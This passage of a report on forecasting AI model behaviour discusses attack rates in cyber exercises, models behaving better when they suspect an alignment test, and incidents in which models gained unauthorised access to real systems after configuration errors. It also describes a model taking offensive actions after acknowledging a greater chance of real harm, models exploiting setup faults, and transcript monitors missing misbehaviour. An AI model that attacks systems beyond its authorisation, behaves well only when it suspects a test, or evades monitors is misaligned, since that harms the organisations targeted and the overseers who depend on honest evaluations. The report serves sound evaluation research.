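| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
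| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but a forecaster should treat them differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry out an attack, so it may attack more often in a setting where attacking is easier, and so may a more capable successor.

Evaluation awareness makes the low scores hard to interpret. In only 2% of its runs on these exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, considered this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice the test.

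Both explanations fit the scores, since each new model differs from the last in both training and awareness. After reading Opus 5.5's reasoning in the replays, AISI's researchers think that suspecting an alignment test generally leads models not to attack. This is the most direct evidence here that recognising a test changes behaviour, but a model might mention the test in its reasoning without acting on it. A stronger experiment would change only a single model's belief about whether it is being tested, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader.

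A model that believes the internet around it is fake may attack because it expects no harm to follow, which can push the results the other way. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be higher than it would be on the real internet. The replays of the July incident suggest that evaluators still shouldn't dismiss such attacks, since Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real people. AISI recommends counting misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

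### What the first search missed

A forecast also depends on whether anyone has found the failures already on record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

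Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had access. Staff came across this set in August 2026, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. The set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

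The wider search may also miss some behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. If a monitor misses such behaviour, a forecast based on its counts will be too low, and the counts after release will seem to confirm the forecast because they will be too low in the same way.

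Anthropic also altered one of these transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It reports that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and took offensive actions anyway, which agrees with AISI's replays. The company believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That forecast is a reasonable guess, but it concerns different conditions and needs its own test.

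Configuration errors are common enough that a test record may show models with more real access than the test's designers intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later scan of the company's internal tests. The company found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox, but it did find several setup faults that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

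### Making a forecast checkable

Almost any outcome would be consistent with the forecast "the new version will be safe with files". A forecast can be checked only if it uses a measure that stays the same before and after release. Williams and colleagues kept the instructions to their grading model the same for this reason. If the coding agent's owner counts every overwrite in the forecast but only those that users complain about after release, the rate will appear to fall even if the agent hasn't changed.

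Registering the forecast in advance prevents later adjustments from improving it. OpenAI's experience shows how much this can matter. The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. Finally, with the outcomes in view, they corrected two errors in the baselines. The p-value here is the chance of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good:

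| Forecasts | p-value against assuming no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not beat either baseline at the usual 0.05 significance level. The researchers publish all three stages and don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. Without the first registration, a reader could not have told the improved forecasts from the original ones.

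The table also shows why the baseline should be simple and strong. Assuming that nothing will change takes no work, and it is often nearly right for a product that changes gradually. A forecasting method that can't beat this baseline may still be useful for spotting exceptions, but its developers should then score it on exceptions it identified in advance.

The choice of score matters as well. If a forecaster gives a behaviour the probability p, and it occurs in K of N replies, the score in this study is

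−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. Nobody can improve their expected score by stating a rate that they don't believe. A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if the behaviour occurs even once, so the researchers used (K + ½)/(N + 1) to turn simulated counts into forecasts. For the coding agent's 10,000 sessions without a deletion, that gives 0.005% instead of zero.

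When averaged over behaviours, however, this score gives little weight to rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the one for extremist content by a factor of 3.5, but the first error affected the score about 40 times as much because fabricated facts are much more common. An owner who worries about rare disasters should therefore also report the factor by which each forecast was wrong.

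It helps to work out beforehand what a clean result would prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, a dangerous agent that fails a test with probability q₁ and an acceptable one that fails with probability q₀. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds that the agent is dangerous change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

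If a dangerous agent fails a test 1% of the time and an acceptable one fails 0.5% of the time, it takes 458 clean runs to cut the odds that the agent is dangerous by a factor of ten. If the test makes the dangerous agent fail 90% of the time and the acceptable one 10% of the time, a single clean run cuts those odds by a factor of nine. But if the dangerous agent recognises the test and behaves well, so that its failure rate q₁ equals the acceptable agent's rate q₀, no number of clean runs changes the odds.

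Forecasts should also be scored in settings the forecaster has not seen in any form. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging tests of agents by how well rankings in one setting predict rankings in another. In a competition for industrial agents, the public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for carrying out tasks. The second figure comes from only 13 teams and could easily be due to chance. Even in planning, where the rankings mostly held up, average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks.

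They consider a random split of the tasks the weakest check, because both halves contain the same kinds of task. A harder check is to leave out an entire kind of equipment, such as hydraulic pumps, and predict performance on it from all the others. They have not yet run the study, but they have set thresholds at which they would consider their own position refuted.

The coding agent's owner could do the same with the existing record by removing every session with credentials, fitting the behaviour model to the rest, and registering a forecast of the overwrite rate in the removed sessions. If the forecast is no more accurate than the average rate in the remaining sessions, the owner has little reason to trust the same method on sessions that combine credentials with no reviewer. Predicting a random tenth of the 10,000 sessions would show little about new conditions, because those sessions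 would resemble the other nine-tenths.
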